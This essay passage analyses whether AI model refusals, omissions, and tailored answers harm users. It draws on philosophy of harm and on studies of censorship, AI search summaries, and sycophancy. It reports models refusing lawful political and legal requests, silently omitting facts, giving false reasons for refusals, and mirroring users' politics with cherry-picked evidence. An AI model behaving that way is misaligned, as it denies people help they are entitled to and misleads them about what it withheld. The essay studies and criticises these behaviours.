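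Hanna replies that the account applies only to events, and that things which never happen may not be events. Batman therefore does not harm Robin whenever he fails to think of helping him. Deciding not to help is an event, but it leaves Robin worse off only if Batman would otherwise have helped. If Batman briefly considers giving away the Batmobile and decides against it, he might just have forgotten the idea had he not made that decision. Hanna accepts that Batman harmed Robin a little by changing his mind about the golf clubs. The Joker surely harmed Robin, and did so only by changing Batman's mind, so it would be odd to call the Joker's act harmful and Batman's change of mind harmless.

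In another paper called *Harm*, De Villiers-Botha (2018) argues that these replies fail. The first excuses people who are too selfish to think of others. If Batman walks past while Robin is drowning and it never occurs to him to help, there is no event to blame him for. The second depends on knowing what would have happened otherwise, and Hanna gives no method for finding out. The third relies on the Joker, who is a distraction. Without him, Batman has just kept a present he meant to give, and Bradley's objection stands.

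De Villiers-Botha allows that failing to benefit someone can be a harm. A rich person who refuses a starving person a life-saving meal may well harm him. She thinks our judgements in such cases depend on ideas about well-being that the comparative account is meant to leave open. That seems right for *the refused question* too, where our verdict depends on how badly the user needed the answer.

A refusal is plainly an event, because the assistant writes a message declining to help, so Hanna's first reply does not cover it. That reply would cover a developer that never considered whether its assistant could explain the law in Kurmanji. De Villiers-Botha's complaint then applies, because a developer that never thought about its users would look better than one that thought about them and decided not to help.

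Hanna also discusses a test proposed by the philosopher Justin Klocksiem. We tend to say that someone harms a person by stepping in to stop her when she is on course to be better off, but only fails to benefit her by not stepping in to make her better off. A model trained on public legal texts can usually describe abortion law unless its developer has trained or instructed it not to, so by this test the refusal looks like a harm. A model that declines because it has no information about a county's new parking rules has only failed to help.

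### Doing and allowing

Many philosophers would ask whether withholding information does harm or only allows it. In an example of Philippa Foot's, rescuers hurrying to save five people from the tide may leave someone elsewhere to die, but they may not drive over a man trapped on the road. A developer whose model declines to answer a question about abortion law seems to be like the rescuers who leave someone to die, because it has not made the law any harder to understand.

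The distinction is less clear when someone withdraws help that is already in place. Jeff McMahan, in *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawing Aid* (1993), imagines a person jumping from a burning building towards a net that a firefighter has set up. An enemy who pulls the net away kills the jumper. But McMahan thinks the firefighter lets the jumper die if he moves the net to catch two other people. A company that stops answering legal questions resembles the firefighter because it is withdrawing its own help. The comparison is too favourable to a company that has encouraged people to rely on its assistant, however, because the firefighter did not persuade anyone to use the net instead of the stairs.

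The more a user relies on an AI system for an answer, the more she loses when it refuses. Suppose an accurate answer is worth 1 to her and no answer is worth 0, and let *q* be the chance that she finds the answer elsewhere after a refusal. Her expected loss from the refusal is 1 − *q*, which is 0.1 if *q* is 0.9 and 0.7 if *q* is 0.3.

Now suppose that *q* was 0.9 before she started using the assistant, and has fallen to 0.3 because she no longer knows where else to look. When the assistant refuses, she is 0.6 worse off than if she had never used it, so the developer cannot say that the refusal left her where she started. She may still have gained overall. If the assistant answers 95% of her questions correctly and refuses the rest, her average across all questions is 0.965, compared with 0.9 before. She is worse off only on the questions it refuses, but those may be the ones that matter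 most to her.

### When the other sources shrink

*q* can also fall for everyone at once. Google now often places an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, above its links. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. People clicked on a search result in 8% of visits to pages with an Overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. This difference remained when the researchers allowed for the length and form of the query, but they could not show that the Overviews caused it. People clicked on a source cited in the Overview only about 1% of the time.

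A randomised experiment by Agarwal and Sen (2026) gives better evidence of cause. They used a browser extension to remove Overviews for some users. More than 1,000 people took part for two weeks, according to their account in ProMarket. When an Overview appeared, clicks on ordinary results fell by 39.8% and searches that ended without a click rose by 34.5%. PPC Land reports that users' experience of searching did not improve.

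The effect on a particular site may be much smaller. Google made Overviews standard in the United States in May 2024 but not in Germany or France that year, so Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, compared search visits to about half a million English Wikipedia articles with visits to the German or French versions. The English articles lost about 5%, or roughly 100 million visits a month. Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so the loss among people who saw an Overview was probably larger. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan also mention research in which Reddit communities became busier after Overviews arrived, perhaps because the summaries often cite Reddit.

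Chatbots send people to other sites less often than search engines do. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) found that 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions led to a visit to another site, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. The figures are not quite comparable, since people use ChatGPT for many things besides looking up information.

Someone who reads a correct summary instead of clicking through to the source still gets the information she wanted, and saves a minute. Access is lost later, if sites that depend on visitors stop publishing. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* reports that Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, and that the company cut 21% of its staff. Google's AI Overviews cannot explain all of this, because Google introduced them two years into that period. But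 if a local newspaper closes for lack of readers, its town loses a source of information even though nobody withheld anything. The summaries may then get worse too, since they draw on the same reporting.

### What assistants refuse

Researchers for the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) sent requests to ten models in March 2026 and classified 13,524 responses. The models refused 14% of requests for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and governments when the target was in Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain or the United States, but 34% when it was in Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand or Turkey, where the authorities punish such criticism. The researchers wrote in English from an Australian internet address, so those countries' laws did not apply to them. When asked for opinions about the same governments, the models refused 41% of requests for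 both groups.

The Board normally reviews Meta's content decisions, and The Next Web's *An Oversight Board study says top AI models are stifling political speech* points out that Meta, which made one of the models, also funds the Board. A more important limitation here is that the test did not include requests for plain facts. A user who cannot get a limerick about the King of Thailand can write one himself, but the user in *the refused question* cannot work out the law by thinking.

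Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked factual questions on 145 topics, many of them drawn from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and events it had censored on social media. They put each question 100 times to nine models, testing seven in 2023 and two in 2025. In Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, and the others between 0% and 2.8%. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, which counts against the idea that the Chinese models refused more simply because they were weaker.

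Chinese rules introduced in 2023 prohibit AI output that endangers "national unity and social stability", among other things, and require approval before public release. The research institute CEIAS says 611 generative AI services had completed the compulsory registration by November 2025. Pan and Xu think the rules are an important cause of the refusals, although their comparison cannot prove it.

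Evidence from other countries is more mixed. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) compared how often models refused questions about political figures. Two Russian systems, GigaChat and YandexGPT, refused very often in Russian, and Chinese companies' models refused more questions about Chinese figures than about others. But the study counted some answers as refusals when the model said it did not know the person, which may be honesty rather than censorship.

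Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, avoided this problem by changing only the place names in a request. They asked for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity, such as organising a petition, and set each request in China, a foreign democracy or an invented country. Four recent Chinese models refused 86% of the requests set in China and 24% of the same requests set abroad. Four American models showed a smaller gap, refusing 23% and 0% respectively. The Chinese models were also more likely to refuse requests to organise people than requests to express an opinion, even when the activity supported the government.

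These results do not show that Chinese models are more political in all their refusals. When Liu and colleagues compared political requests with other harmful ones, the difference between Chinese and American models could easily have been due to chance.

### Silent omissions

A user who gets an open refusal knows she still lacks an answer and can look elsewhere, but a silent omission doesn't give her that chance. When asked about internet censorship, one Chinese model in Pan and Xu's study wrote that the government manages the internet in accordance with the law and left out the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, 23% of the Chinese-language answers to political requests evaded the request without openly refusing it, for instance by sending the user to official channels, compared with 2% of the English answers.

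Silent omissions also mislead, because people reasonably treat silence as evidence. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 40% chance that her state's abortion ban has an exception that covers her. She asks an assistant to describe the law, and expects it to mention such an exception 95% of the time if one exists. It describes the ban and mentions no exception. By Bayes' rule, her credence should fall to

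(0.4 × 0.05) / (0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 1) ≈ 0.03.

If the developer had set up the assistant never to mention exceptions, its silence is no evidence either way, and her credence should have stayed at 40%. She reasoned correctly from a false assumption about the assistant, and is now almost sure that the law offers her no help. If the assistant had openly refused, her credence would have stayed at 40% and she would still be looking.

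American consumer law draws a similar line. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy on companies that secretly steer their AI systems. The law firm Reed Smith explains that deception under the existing statute includes an important omission likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. According to another firm, Arnold & Porter (2026), a company could avoid liability by disclosing its model's aims truthfully and prominently enough to change what customers expect. In the example, that would mean telling the woman that the assistant does not discuss exceptions.

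It is not enough for an assistant to say openly that it is refusing if the reason it gives is false. In the Oversight Board's test, Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping, and at least once wrote that it could not criticise any political leader in this way. It produced all five flyers against Donald Trump. A user who believed the explanation would think the assistant treated all leaders alike. The Board wants companies to tell users when a law, a company policy or government pressure has affected an answer.

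Some omissions don't come from a developer's policy. Pan and Xu note that decades of censorship have removed material from the Chinese-language internet, so a model trained on it may have learned little that it could withhold. *State media control influences large language models* (2026) found that commercial models gave more positive answers about China's leaders and institutions when asked in Chinese than in English. A developer that did nothing to cause this has not withheld anything, but the reader's evidence is as incomplete as if it had.

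### Withholding for people's own good

Withholding information from people can make their beliefs more accurate. Goldman's *Epistemic Paternalism* (1991) gives the example of American trials, where judges can exclude relevant evidence if it is likely to mislead the jury. Jurors might, for instance, treat a defendant's old convictions as proof that he is guilty now. Goldman called this epistemic paternalism, which means controlling what people learn, without asking them, so that they will believe more truths. Veritists, who judge practices by whether they lead to true beliefs, can hardly object to it in principle.

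Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij's *Epistemic Paternalism: A Defence* (2013) argues that we need epistemic paternalism because we are overconfident and so unlikely to correct our own biases voluntarily. He sets two conditions. The evidence must make it highly likely that everyone affected will be better off as a knower, and our other reasons, including moral ones, must not count against the practice.

An assistant will seldom meet the first condition. A jury has one question to decide, and lawyers for both sides can argue about what the judge leaves out. An assistant's millions of users have different purposes, and nobody argues on their behalf about what it withholds. A rule against repeating early rumours about a shooting may keep most people from believing something false, but it could also stop someone who lives nearby from learning which streets to avoid. Refusing to explain abortion law does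 not meet the condition, because it does not improve the user's beliefs at all.

The developer might instead worry about her welfare, since a wrong answer could lead her to break the law. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 to her, a wrong answer is worth −5, and the assistant would be right 90% of the time. Answering then has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4. Refusing is worth *q*, the probability that she gets an answer elsewhere, assuming that her other sources are reliable. If *q* is 0.9, because she will call a legal advice line, the assistant should refuse. If *q* is 0.3, it should answer, even though its accuracy has not changed. A developer therefore cannot know whether refusing protects its users unless it knows how many of them could get an answer elsewhere.

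Withholding information to protect other people is not paternalism. If a chemist with honest intentions asks how to make a nerve agent, a refusal may set back his work and still be right, because the next person to ask could use the answer to kill people. Calling the refusal a harm to the chemist does not settle whether it is wrong. Hanna makes the same point with an example in which Batman may greatly harm Robin by deciding not to give him a fortune, yet is entitled to keep it.

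This kind of safety concern was the stated reason for some refusals in the Oversight Board's test. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to write a flyer against the King of Thailand because the flyer could put people at risk. A protester in Bangkok could go to prison for insulting the king, which would be a good reason to warn him but is a weaker reason to refuse him. He may understand the danger better than the developer does and have decided to accept it.

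### Costs that nobody sees

An assistant's refusal leaves much less evidence than a dangerous answer, which someone can save and send to a newspaper. As Liu and colleagues observe, researchers can find and count deleted social media posts, but only the user who receives a refusal sees it. She may not know how it harmed her, because she doesn't know what the answer would have been. Economists have long complained, similarly, that drug regulators are blamed for approving a dangerous drug but rarely for the deaths of patients waiting for a good one.

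Suppose 10,000 people ask which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, and one of them would use the answer to do harm worth 500 on the scale used above. If *q* is 0.9 for the others, each of them loses 0.1 when refused, or about 1,000 in total. Refusing everyone does twice as much harm as it prevents, but no single user loses enough to complain. Some philosophers would reject this sum because they deny that any number of small inconveniences can outweigh a serious injury. Their objection applies to fewer cases as *q* falls and the losses stop being small.

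Developers may also make their models refuse too much because they are punished only when the models refuse too little. The Chinese models in Liu and colleagues' experiment refused 42% of requests for help with criticising a government, although these requests did not involve mobilising anyone. When the researchers asked the models to classify such requests, three of the four correctly classified 95% of them as involving no mobilisation. The companies' caution would explain this, but so might safety training on other subjects, and the experiment cannot distinguish between the two.

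The harm that refusals cause often goes unseen, but so does the harm they prevent, because nobody reports a poisoning that did not happen. Developers could still learn more by testing assistants on legitimate questions and by asking users, a few days after a refusal, whether they found the answer elsewhere. They would also have to count evasive answers. If an audit counted only open refusals, a developer could improve its score by having the assistant quietly leave things out, which is worse for the user.

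## Different answers for different people, or one answer for all

The two minimum-wage answers each cited only the studies that suited the user's politics. The first user got studies that found job losses, and the second got studies that found none. An audit of refusals would miss this problem because both users got a full reply, and the bias shows only when someone compares the two answers.

The difference between users' answers can't be the whole harm, though it may be a sign of something wrong, or make it worse. Suppose two users each get an answer that gives half of the evidence, and the developer removes the difference by sending everybody the first answer. The first user is as badly informed as before, and the second has only exchanged one half of the evidence for the other.

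### Which differences matter

If two answers state conflicting facts, at least one of them is false. Selecting different facts for different people is much weaker evidence of a problem. A woman with liver disease needs to hear about a supplement's effects on the liver, and a healthy man may not. The selection is suspect when the reason for it has no bearing on the question, as with the politics of the users who asked about the minimum wage. Some differences in framing are also harmless, such as telling one reader "10%" and another "one in ten", but calling the same wage rise a "boost" to one reader and a "burden" to another probably does harm. On value judgements, an assistant can properly make different recommendations to people who have told it that they care about different things.

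Answers can also differ in quality, when some people get vaguer, less accurate or less frequent help. This need not favour any viewpoint.

Tailored slant widens disagreement between users, which uniform slant doesn't. The tailored answers moved the two users' credences about job losses from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.9 and 0.1, doubling the gap between them. If both had read the first answer, they might have ended at 0.9 and 0.5, no further apart than before. Uniform slant is riskier, though, because average inaccuracy would be 0.13 if the rise leads to job losses and 0.53 if it doesn't, whereas the tailored answers leave it at 0.41 either way.

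### How approval becomes agreement

Sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to tell users what they already believe or want to hear, can arise without anyone planning it. One likely cause is a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer. Developers train a second model to predict those choices by giving each answer a score, called a reward, and then adjust the assistant so that it earns high scores. In the usual version, if two answers have rewards r₁ and r₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is

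1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

Training can turn a mild preference among raters into a nearly fixed trait. Suppose that, between two equally good answers, raters pick the one that agrees with them 60% of the time. The agreeable answer then has a reward about 0.405 higher. Training pushes the assistant towards higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting from the original model. If the penalty has a weight of 0.1, the best-scoring policy multiplies the odds of agreeing by e^(0.405/0.1), or about 57. An assistant that used to agree half the time would then agree about 98% of the time. These numbers are invented, and developers can train against the habit.

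The Effective Altruism Forum post *yes boss the ai that always agrees with you is not helping* describes a further danger, that models learn to defend wrong answers with fabricated or, more relevant here, cherry-picked evidence. Marcus, in *sycophantic AI distorts belief, manufacturing certainty where there should be doubt*, quotes a paper that contrasts sycophancy with hallucination and calls sycophancy "a bias in the selection of the data people see". Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that wage rises reduce employment. Three genuine studies, each twice as likely to appear if this is true as if it is false, would raise her estimate to 89%. Three of the opposite kind would lower it to 11%. If her first question determines which three she sees, she becomes confident without learning anything about wages.

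Declan Humphreys argues in *AI’s Epistemic Harm* (2025), an article in *Philosophy & Technology*, that training on human feedback can harm people as inquirers. He focuses on political and moral bias. The preferences of designers and of the workers who rate answers combine into a "bias of crowds", which the model passes on to people who use it to find things out. In a conference talk, *Human-in-the-feedback-loop* (2025), he turns to sycophancy and asks whether the same process can produce a collective epistemic vice (a bad habit of inquiry) in a system that has no character of its own.

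The article and the talk describe nearly opposite failures. In the article, the model gives everyone answers that reflect the raters' leanings, while in the talk it gives each person answers that reflect their own. The same training could plausibly produce either failure. If most raters share an opinion, a fixed slant will please them, but if they disagree and the model can tell who holds which view, it will score better by mirroring each of them.

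### When the user's politics show

Most experiments on this keep a question fixed and change what the model is told about the person asking. *Framing the Narrative* gave models questions from American, British and Australian election surveys, along with short biographies of 2,700 invented users who varied in ideology, race, gender, age and education. Every model shifted its answers towards the user's political side. On a five-point scale, the gap between answers to liberals and answers to conservatives ranged from 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B. Race, gender, age and education had small and inconsistent effects.

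The effect of loaded wording varied more between models. Swapping a term such as "undocumented migrants" for "illegal immigrants" reversed the side a model took in 16.9% of matched pairs for the seven models with public weights, and in 4.2% for the three closed ones. In multiple-choice questions, GPT-6 Luna's answer reversed in 20.9% of pairs, while those of Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reversed in at most 0.9%, so the fault can be avoided. But picking a number on a survey scale is quite different from explaining the evidence to a worried café owner, and the study did not examine the effect on readers.

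Fu and colleagues asked for short commentaries, which is closer to ordinary use. Their most useful finding is that a model can shift its answers toward the user's politics in response to one kind of signal but not another. They measured how much further right a model's answers were for right-leaning signals than for left-leaning ones. For Llama 3.3 70B, the gap was 10.3 points when the user stated an opinion and 4.6 when the prompt only described the user's political type. For Kimi K2.5, the gap was 15.8 points with the description but −5.2 with a stated opinion, meaning its answers moved away from the user's view. A test that used only stated opinions would have missed Kimi's sycophancy. Across the 13 models, susceptibility to the two signals had a correlation of −0.76, though 13 models are too few to estimate the relationship precisely.

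Tailoring to a description is also harder for the user to spot, because a user who hasn't said what she thinks has less reason to suspect that the assistant is agreeing with her. The share of answers that treated one position as the only defensible one rose from 18% to 38% when the user stated an opinion, but only to 30% when the user gave just a description, even though the answers had clearly shifted sides.

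Real assistants seldom receive a user's biography, but they may have months of the user's conversations. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) used participants' own interaction histories. Two models explained ten political topics, including abortion, inflation and trade, and participants rated how closely the explanations reflected their own views. The models also inferred each participant's politics, and the participant judged the inference's accuracy. Using real histories is more realistic than giving a model a label for the user, but these ratings don't measure whether an explanation left anything out.

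Research on personal quarrels shows more clearly what sycophancy does to people. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. In randomised experiments, participants who got such endorsement became less willing to repair the quarrel but trusted the assistant more. The increase in trust makes it less likely that competition will cure sycophancy, because the users who are harmed are satisfied with the product.

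### Language, country and quality

The user's language can change an answer even if the model has no other information about her. *State media control influences large language models* found this with questions about China's leaders, and *Model Audit* later tested newer systems. It uses a panel of models to judge whether the answer to a Chinese prompt is more favourable than the answer to the same prompt in another language. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 22.5% of the prompts in one or both languages and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8%, and the panel typically rates a refusal as less favourable than a real answer. A model that answers in Chinese but refuses in English may therefore seem more favourable to a leader in Chinese, when the real difference is whether the user gets an answer.

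The country under discussion matters too. CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision* found that all eight models in one test recommended more escalatory responses for the United States, Britain and France than for China and Russia. An official in Beijing would then get more cautious advice than an official in London who consulted the same model. The advice also varied by model. Llama 8B, Gemini 1.5 and Qwen2 tended to recommend escalation, while Claude, GPT, Mistral and the larger Llama 70B tended to recommend reducing the conflict. These systems are old and their successors may behave differently, but two governments that trusted different assistants in a crisis could be misled in ways that made each other's behaviour harder to predict.

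Differences in quality are the hardest to justify. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024), Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara added short biographies to factual questions and found that models did worse for users who were less educated, less fluent in English or from outside the United States. Claude 3 Opus refused nearly 11% of questions from less educated non-native English speakers, compared with 3.6% when the prompt had no biography. Political identity can have a similar effect. In *Framing the Narrative*, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave usable ratings for only 59% of the prompts with biographies, and failed more often when the invented user was conservative.

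Someone holding any of the five views can condemn this, though for different reasons. The person asking may make a worse decision, believe something false or get less than her share of information. Even if she ends up fine because a neighbour told her the answer, the developer has still served her worse because of her schooling. The theory of epistemic injustice was meant to capture this kind of complaint.

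### The trouble with one answer

A developer could prevent much of this by giving everyone the same answer to the same question, but that answer may reflect some cultures' views more than others'. QOSHE's *The 3 AI Problem* (2025) describes research that gave GPT the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about religion, family and politics. GPT's responses clustered with those of English-speaking Protestant societies and diverged from common opinion in the Philippines and Nigeria. If everyone got that model's opinion of divorce, a user in Manila would get a foreign opinion. González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue for including a wider range of perspectives in training, on grounds of knowledge as well as fairness. This would help only if the model kept the perspectives distinct, since averaging them could produce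 an opinion that nobody in either country holds.

In *Conformism, Ignorance & Injustice*, Miragoli (2024) gives a more general reason to expect that minority perspectives will be underrepresented. He describes systems that learn from data as epistemically conformist, because they treat information as relevant only if, and because, it is statistically dominant. His example is Irina, an adolescent who searches Google to understand her new feelings for other girls. Most of what she finds reflects heterosexual experience, and some of it is crudely sexual, so she comes away with a picture of herself that she doesn't recognise.

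Irina would probably do better with a current chatbot, which can respond to a description of her situation as well as to a few common search terms. If her own words point to something rarer, she needn't get the most common answer in the training data. Miragoli's argument is stronger when the user lacks the words. In *Pressing Matters*, Ramsoomair (2025) doubts that a system trained on existing text can identify what nobody has described in that text. She worries that smooth, agreeable prose removes "epistemic friction", the productive clash between people whose experiences differ. Carmita Wood and women like her had to argue their way to the idea of sexual harassment. In 1975, an assistant could have summarized employment law very well for her without including that idea.

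The evidence that AI models give similar answers is stronger for errors than for vocabulary. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg, compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among the three wrong options, they would have matched about a third of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them, so asking a second assistant is a weaker check than it seems.

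The models also seem to leave out the same opinions. In the study of Overton pluralism, the eight models together covered only 69% of Americans' views. If each had covered a random 38%, roughly what each covered alone, the eight together would have covered about 98%.

### A loss that no user suffers

Three doctors sit on a panel that decides difficult cases by majority vote. Each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The panel is right when at least two of them are, which happens with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 89.6%. If all three start following the advice of the same assistant, which is right 85% of the time, each doctor becomes more accurate, but the panel's accuracy falls to 85% because they now all make the same mistakes.

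None of the doctors has grounds for complaint. On the accuracy view, the assistant has improved each doctor's beliefs, and any doctor who gave it up while the others kept using it would make more mistakes. Farmers face the same problem when they all plant the highest-yielding potato. Each farmer chose well, but one blight can destroy the whole district's crop.

An effect is a harm only if it is eventually bad for someone. Here it is bad for the extra patients whose cases the panel gets wrong, most of whom have never used the assistant and won't know that they are the extra ones. In other cases the victims are harder to find. If historians who all use one assistant stop asking an unfashionable question, people in forty years may lack the answer without knowing they could have had it. *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) accordingly treats damage to people's collective capacity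 to form accurate beliefs as a risk in its own right. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "epistemic drift" for one danger that poorly aligned AI agents pose to shared knowledge.

An experiment with short stories shows the pattern in real work. Doshi and Hauser, in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), let some of about 300 writers get story ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated those writers' stories as more creative and better written, especially when the writer was not very creative to begin with. But the stories were also more alike. Stories differ from beliefs, and less varied fiction is less harmful than a wrong diagnosis. Still, each writer had good reason to accept help that made the stories less varied as a group.

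It is uncertain how much AI will narrow public understanding. Peterson (2025), in *AI and the problem of knowledge collapse*, expects that models will tend to produce output near the centre of what they learned from, and that heavy reliance on them could have this effect. He adds that people, unlike models, can seek out diversity, but they will do so only if they can tell that something is missing or if they benefit from being different, as an investor or a scientist hoping for a discovery does. *A Theory of Information, Variation* (2025) compares generative AI to compost, which reduces many inputs to a uniform mass but can feed new growth if somebody cultivates it.

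Tailoring answers to each user does not automatically supply the missing variety. An assistant that infers a user's opinions from her political type gives her the standard opinions of that type. A conservative who favours strict environmental rules, for example, gets the same commentary as other conservatives, which reflects their average view rather than hers.

### The case for tailoring

A good teacher explains inflation differently to a child and to an accountant without contradicting herself. Marchal and colleagues expect that AI systems could adapt lessons to a learner's needs and open specialised subjects to people who now find them inaccessible. If everyone gets the same answer but it is too technical for half of them, they don't have equal access to the information.

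The stronger case for giving people different answers concerns their values. Two patients ask about an operation that would probably lengthen their lives but has a 5% risk of leaving them unable to live alone. One has said that she wants to see her grandchildren grow up, the other that she dreads depending on anybody. An assistant that gave both the same recommendation would be imposing someone's ranking of longer life and independence, most likely the developer's. Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly* describes possible tools for reflection that put people more in touch with their own values. Advice based on each patient's values could do that, as long as the assistant tells both patients that the risk is 5%.

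*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) describes sycophancy as a failure at the boundary between social alignment and epistemic integrity, or roughly between getting along with the user and being honest with her. The patients show where that boundary might be. The assistant may use a user's values to judge what the facts mean for her, but not to decide what the facts are or to leave out any that would affect her choice.

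### Would either user object?

A developer could turn this into a test by showing each user the other's answer and asking whether she objects. The two patients probably would not, since each could say that the other's advice was right for the other woman. The child and the accountant would not object either. But the conservative environmentalist would object if she saw that her opinion got a fairer hearing when the user had no label. So would the user who got a refusal because of a line in her biography about leaving school early.

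The minimum-wage users are less predictable. A committed partisan who is shown the opposite answer may call it propaganda and remain happy with her own. In Stray and colleagues' survey, people rated answers that argued only for their side at least as fair as balanced ones. It would be better to ask her whether she wishes her answer had included anything from the other one. A café owner deciding how many people to hire has an obvious reason to say yes. A voter who wants only arguments for her side may say no, but being satisfied with her answer doesn't make her better informed.

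The test also misses harms that the users share. If an assistant tells two founders that their hopeless business plans are brilliant, they can compare answers and find nothing to object to. Identical answers always pass, whatever they omit, so the test cannot detect the panel of doctors' problem. It checks only for tailoring, and a developer would need to check accuracy and variety separately.

Tailored slant is hard to notice partly because users don't normally see each other's answers. A company could check for it by sending the same question from pairs of contrasting invented users and paying real people of both kinds to compare the answers. It could also let users ask what the assistant would have told someone who disagreed with them. That would do little for people who never ask, but it would let the café owner find the missing studies in a few seconds.

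## Who decides what is harmful when people disagree?

A café owner and a committed partisan can read both minimum-wage answers, agree about which studies each one left out, and still disagree about whether either answer harmed anyone. A developer still has to train its assistant to answer one way or another, and a regulator has to decide whether to fine the developer.

More evidence would end some of these disagreements. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked experts who is exposed to AI risks and who should deal with them. They describe disagreement about exposure as largely empirical, since better data could in principle resolve it, and disagreement about responsibility as largely normative, since it depends on how people weigh, for example, a distant cause against a nearby one. Disputes about harm contain both kinds. Whether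 the supplement damages livers is an empirical question, but whether a false belief about a medieval battle is bad for the person who holds it is largely a normative one.

### Is someone mistaken?

Realists about harm think that when two people disagree about whether an answer harmed someone, at least one of them is wrong, even if nobody can tell which. This fits how people change their minds. Those who once thought leaded petrol harmless were wrong about what lead does to children, but they had the same standard of harm as we do. Someone who calls the one-sided safety summary harmless will usually take it back on learning that the reader has liver disease. The argument is weaker for the wrong date, because there is no undiscovered fact that would change anyone's mind.

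Contextualists reply that "harm" works like "tall". A man of 190 centimetres can truthfully be called tall compared with his colleagues and short compared with basketball players. Similarly, a critic can truthfully call an AI's answer harmful compared with the best possible answer, while a company can truthfully deny that it is harmful compared with having no assistant. Alastair Norcross defends a view of this kind in *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance* (2025). Ben Eggleston objects that it would let a speaker say that he truthfully called an act a harming yesterday, even though the act was not a harming. Norcross accepts that some implications are strange, and points out that he was proposing a radically different approach.

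Johansson and Risberg argue in *A Simple Analysis of Harm* that "harm" doesn't behave like "tall", whose threshold changes with the conversation. People discussing deaths can still truly call a mosquito bite harmful, so the threshold for harm does not rise with the seriousness of the conversation. This argument is less effective when applied to the critic and the company, who disagree about the baseline and not about how bad something must be to count as harm. They have a better argument for that case. Whether an act is wrong does not seem to vary with the conversation, and a developer can only release the assistant or not. If harm varied with the conversation, it is hard to see how a rule against harming could guide that decision.

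Their own proposal is that an event harms someone if and only if it adversely affects her well-being. They test it on a case in which Batman gives Robin a very good set of golf clubs but would otherwise have given him an even better set. The gift affects Robin's well-being positively, so it benefits him. By the same reasoning, an answer that raises a user's chance of making a sound decision from 60% to 70% benefits her, even if a better answer would have raised it to 90%. On this view, critics who call the answer harmful because it falls short of 90% would be mistaken.

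That verdict is clear, but it may not persuade anyone who didn't already share it, because Johansson and Risberg leave "adversely affects" undefined. They admit that their account is less informative than its rivals, but count it as an advantage that it leaves unclear cases unclear. If De Villiers-Botha is right that verdicts about harm depend on ideas about well-being, people who disagree about whether the wrong date is harmful are really disagreeing about whether knowledge is good for us in itself. A realist about harm would then have to hold that this question has a right answer too.

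### Could a relativist object to a censor?

Relativists deny that this question has a single right answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* distinguishes between the claim that moral disagreement is deep and widespread, the claim that moral judgements are true or justified only relative to some group of people, and the advice that we should tolerate those with whom we disagree. Present-day defenders of some form of relativism include Gilbert Harman, Jesse Prinz, J. David Velleman and David Wong.

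Suppose a teenager in a strict religious community asks an assistant for the best arguments against her faith, and the answer leads her to abandon it. Her parents think the answer did her terrible harm, while a secular teacher thinks it helped her. They may agree about everything that happened to her afterwards, including the quarrels at home and the new friends. If they still disagree after years of honest argument, a relativist will conclude that there is no further fact for either to be wrong about, and that the answer was harmful by the parents' standards and beneficial by the teacher's.

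The same reasoning seems to protect a censor who orders an assistant to refuse questions about a massacre because, by his standards, the truth would harm citizens by weakening national unity. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism*, critics of relativism consider this kind of result the most serious objection to it, because if every standard is as good as any other, then "anything goes".

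Relativists can still condemn the censor by their own standards and campaign against him, since relativism doesn't require them to be tolerant. They can also show that he fails by his own standards. For example, an official who hides the death toll of a flood to keep order may leave people unprepared for the next one, and then face more disorder. And relativism about harm doesn't make the death toll relative, so if he has the assistant deny that anyone died, that denial is false.

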